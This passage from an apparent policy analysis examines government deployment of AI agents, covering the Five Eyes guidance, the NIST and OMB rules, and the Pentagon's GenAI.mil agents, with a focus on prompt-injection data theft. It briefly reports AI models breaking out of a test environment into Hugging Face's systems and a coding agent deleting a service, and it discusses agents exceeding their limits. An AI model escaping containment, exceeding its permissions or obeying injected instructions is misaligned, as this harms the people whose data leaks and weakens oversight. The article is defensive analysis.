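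The agencies acknowledge that input controls are only a partial remedy, so they recommend several overlapping layers of defense. But the guidance would be little help to an office with a small security team in deciding which of the 100 practices to adopt first.

### How strict is "low-risk and non-sensitive"?

The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the benefits agent, which handles home addresses and payment records. It also rules out much of the office work that agencies hope to automate.

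The rest of the guidance is less strict. In the conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they do not rule such actions out.

The guidance tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it sets no threshold for "low-risk". Reversibility is a particularly useful test for the benefits office, because staff can correct a wrong entry in a case file but can't undo the disclosure of the woman's address to her former partner.

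The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a softer position in a July follow-up, shortly after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It repeated its security advice but encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It also expected agents to become very useful to cyber defenders.

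The "only" in the May guidance is therefore best read as advice for the present. Until standards and testing methods mature, the six agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also mention the option of simplifying or abolishing a tedious process instead of giving it to an agent.

### US rules for agents are mostly still drafts

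The Five Eyes guidance is advisory. A stronger requirement could come through the SP 800-53 controls, which US agencies already have to use. NIST is developing overlays that specify how these controls apply to particular kinds of systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST published an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but it had posted no draft of either agent overlay by 20 October, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS.

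An agent overlay might, for example, require a reviewer to ask whether an agent that reads strangers' mail can also send out records.

In January, CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking experiments, invited comments on agent security until 9 March through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In February it started a programme on agent standards. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The centre, which is not a regulator, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated role is to be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

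Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), is working on how systems should identify agents and decide what they may do. In a concept paper that NIST (2026) announced in February, the centre also asked for ideas on preventing prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "soliciting comments", and the centre has not yet published a draft project description.

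NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two of the project's staff, reports that early deployments put new features and quick results ahead of security. For example, people often share their own passwords with agents, so the logs don't show whether the agent or the person acted. The post also compares an agent's constant approval requests to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

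On 9 November, NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a classification of attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. This edition focuses on attacks on agents, according to NIST's bulletin of the same day, and is open for comment until 18 December. It should help agencies and suppliers use the same terms in contracts and test reports, but it doesn't require testing.

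In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI in general. It required agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use and human oversight. Roughly, AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

How closely agencies must manage the risks of an AI use depends on how that use is classified. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

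A test based on decisions is also a poor guide to the risk of injection. The benefits agent would almost certainly count as high-impact if it decided claims, but it might not if it only drafted letters while a case worker decided the claims. An attacker could get an address out of either version, because the leak depends on what the agent can read and send.

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. He also told them to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

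### Half a million agents at the Pentagon

The largest known government deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Gemini tool that lets staff build an agent by describing what they want in ordinary language. All 3 million personnel can use it without knowing how to code, according to *Launch of Agent Designer* from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses for itself).

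*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, in Breaking Defense, quotes a Pentagon official's count of over 103,000 agents built by staff by mid-April and used in more than 1.1 million sessions. A session is one use of one agent by one person. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, later Defense One material sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million agents. Google sells the tool, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

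The number of agents is a poor measure of how much people use them. The April figures work out at about 11 sessions per agent over nearly five weeks. The official also gave a current average of 180,000 sessions a week, which is below the average of at least 220,000 for the whole period, so use had probably fallen after an initial rush. A few popular agents may account for thousands of sessions each, and many others may be experiments that their makers soon abandoned.

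Figures for the portal as a whole conflict. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million people had used it and about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure above that 1.7 million total. The officials may have been counting different things. By any count, use has grown greatly since the start of 2025, when only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

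What the agents can reach matters more for security. The launch notice mentions agents that carry out tasks in several steps, take in "various data sources" and pass from one user to a whole team. Its examples include an app that analyses financial data and an agent that turns images containing controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos. CUI is unclassified information that law or government policy still requires agencies to protect, such as medical records or some technical drawings.

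The agents therefore have access to private data. They probably also read some text written by outsiders, because military offices handle many documents from contractors and the public. But neither the launch notice nor the official's statement lists the agents' tools, so people outside the department can't tell whether the agents can send email, fetch web pages or save files to shared folders, any of which could leak data.

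The official told Breaking Defense that the agents' authorization at Impact Level 5 shows that the system "meets rigorous security controls". But staff built the agents after that approval and chose their data and instructions, so the approval is weak evidence that any particular agent is secure. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the Pentagon's AI office, also praised a team that tests the safety and reliability of AI workflows. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether these tests include hostile documents.

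The risk is also changing as the department adds models and features. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT launched with chat, files, projects and custom chatbots, and the Pentagon says more features will follow. Grok 4 did worst in the 2025 leak tests by Rall and colleagues, though the Pentagon may well be using a newer, more resistant version.

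Officials also plan to put advanced models on secret and top-secret networks, where isolation makes leaks to outsiders much harder but doesn't keep out hostile documents.

### Civilian agencies and Britain

Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in a conference speech that the department no longer had the staff to keep a person in the loop, so agents should do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). But he wanted agents to have minimal privileges and to be used only in agencies that have analysed their networks and monitor them continuously.

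This position is more careful than the headline suggests. But an agency that gives up human review would also need software to check each outgoing message, which network monitoring can't do. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.

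These conference remarks don't describe what any particular agent can do. The clearest estimate of benefits came from a State Department official, who said the chatbot StateChat saves staff an average of about two hours a week.

In the last three months of 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants a similar tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is close to the State Department's estimate, though both figures rely on people's impressions. A separate evaluation at the UK's Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

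Copilot in this trial was an assistant, not a fully autonomous agent, but it could search an employee's mail and files. In January 2025, the month after the trial ended, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product that a count of minutes saved would not have revealed.

### The dispute over pace

If each of the Pentagon's half a million heavy users saved two hours a week, the department would gain a million hours a week, equal to about 25,000 full-time staff. The true figure could be much lower, because people are bad at estimating their own time savings and may spend some of the saved time correcting the AI's work. But even a quarter of those hours would be valuable to agencies that have lost staff.

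Holding back on agents also creates a security risk, because employees who can't get an approved tool may paste the same documents into a personal account on a public chatbot. The agency then can't limit what the tool does or see the logs. Agencies can't easily tell how common this is, because people who break the rules rarely report themselves, so official statistics would make a ban on agents look safer than it was.

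Supporters of wide use also expect agencies to learn from it. An official at the National Institutes of Health said that AI lets researchers find out within days, instead of months, that an idea doesn't work. At the Library of Congress, introducing a tool has exposed places where teams need to work together better. Andrew Mapes, another senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, argues on military grounds that the US is in a race and can't take five to ten years to introduce each new technology.

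The case for restraint rests partly on how much damage an agent can do with permissions it doesn't need. Breaking Defense cites a report that an Amazon coding agent deleted a software service to rebuild it, accidentally causing a 13-hour outage. The incident doesn't measure how often injections succeed, but an attacker could exploit the same unneeded permissions.

Staff who build their own agents by describing a task in plain language may not know that connecting a shared mailbox lets strangers write to the agent. If a colleague copies the agent, the copy has the same vulnerability. An agency with too few people to review an agent's actions may also have too few to investigate a leak.

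The chance to learn by using agents is a good reason to run small, reversible trials. It is a much weaker reason to deploy agents that could leak personal data, because the office might not notice a leak and so would not learn from it.

### Do the deployments contradict the guidance?

The Pentagon advertises its agents for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive by definition. Read literally, this conflicts with the Five Eyes guidance, which limits agents to non-sensitive tasks. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, helped write that guidance.

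The conflict may be smaller in practice, because an agent that can read sensitive data may still be unable to do much harm. The table shows which of the three conditions for data theft apply to three of the Pentagon's examples and one hypothetical agent.

| Agent | Does it read outsiders' text? | Does it see sensitive data? | Can it send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report on an exercise from a unit's own notes | Rarely | Often | No, if a person submits the draft |
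| Turns CUI images into memos | Yes, if any images come from outside | Yes | No, if it only returns a memo |
| Analyses financial data | Yes, if it reads suppliers' invoices | Yes | Unknown |
| Answers email from the public (hypothetical) | Yes | Depends on what it can search | Yes |

The first two agents seem reasonably safe from data theft, provided their answers can't load outside images. A hostile document could still put a false statement into a memo, but the user has a chance to catch it. According to the Pentagon official, some of the most popular agents draft standard staff documents like the report in the first row. Most of the half a million agents can therefore probably take only low-risk actions, although many can read riskier material.

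Even if 99% of the agents were harmless, 5,000 would still need attention. The department could find them without reviewing every agent by hand, using software that lists each agent's data sources and tools and flags those that meet all three conditions.

Without such a list, it could examine a random sample. If none of $n$ randomly chosen agents meets all three conditions, the share of such agents in the whole population is, with 95% confidence, below about

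$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the department sampled 300 of half a million agents and found none dangerous, up to 5,000 dangerous agents could still exist. With a sample of 3,000, that number would fall to 500. The department should also sample by session, because one popular agent with a mail tool could matter more than thousands of abandoned ones. It could then send hostile test documents to the flagged agents and publish how often the attacks succeed, without naming the agents or their weaknesses.

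Under current rules, agencies may not keep this kind of data. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that staff who use AI for "personal convenience" don't have to follow the usual rules on keeping records, as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Other rules may still require agencies to keep security logs, but investigators may also need the text the agent read.

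Incident reporting has a similar gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) encourages AI developers, and some organisations that deploy agents, to notify the government when an agent exceeds its limits. But the practices are voluntary, and their definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed. If an agent leaked an address because of instructions in a stranger's email, the leak would not count as a control incident, although it could if the agent had acted on its own initiative.
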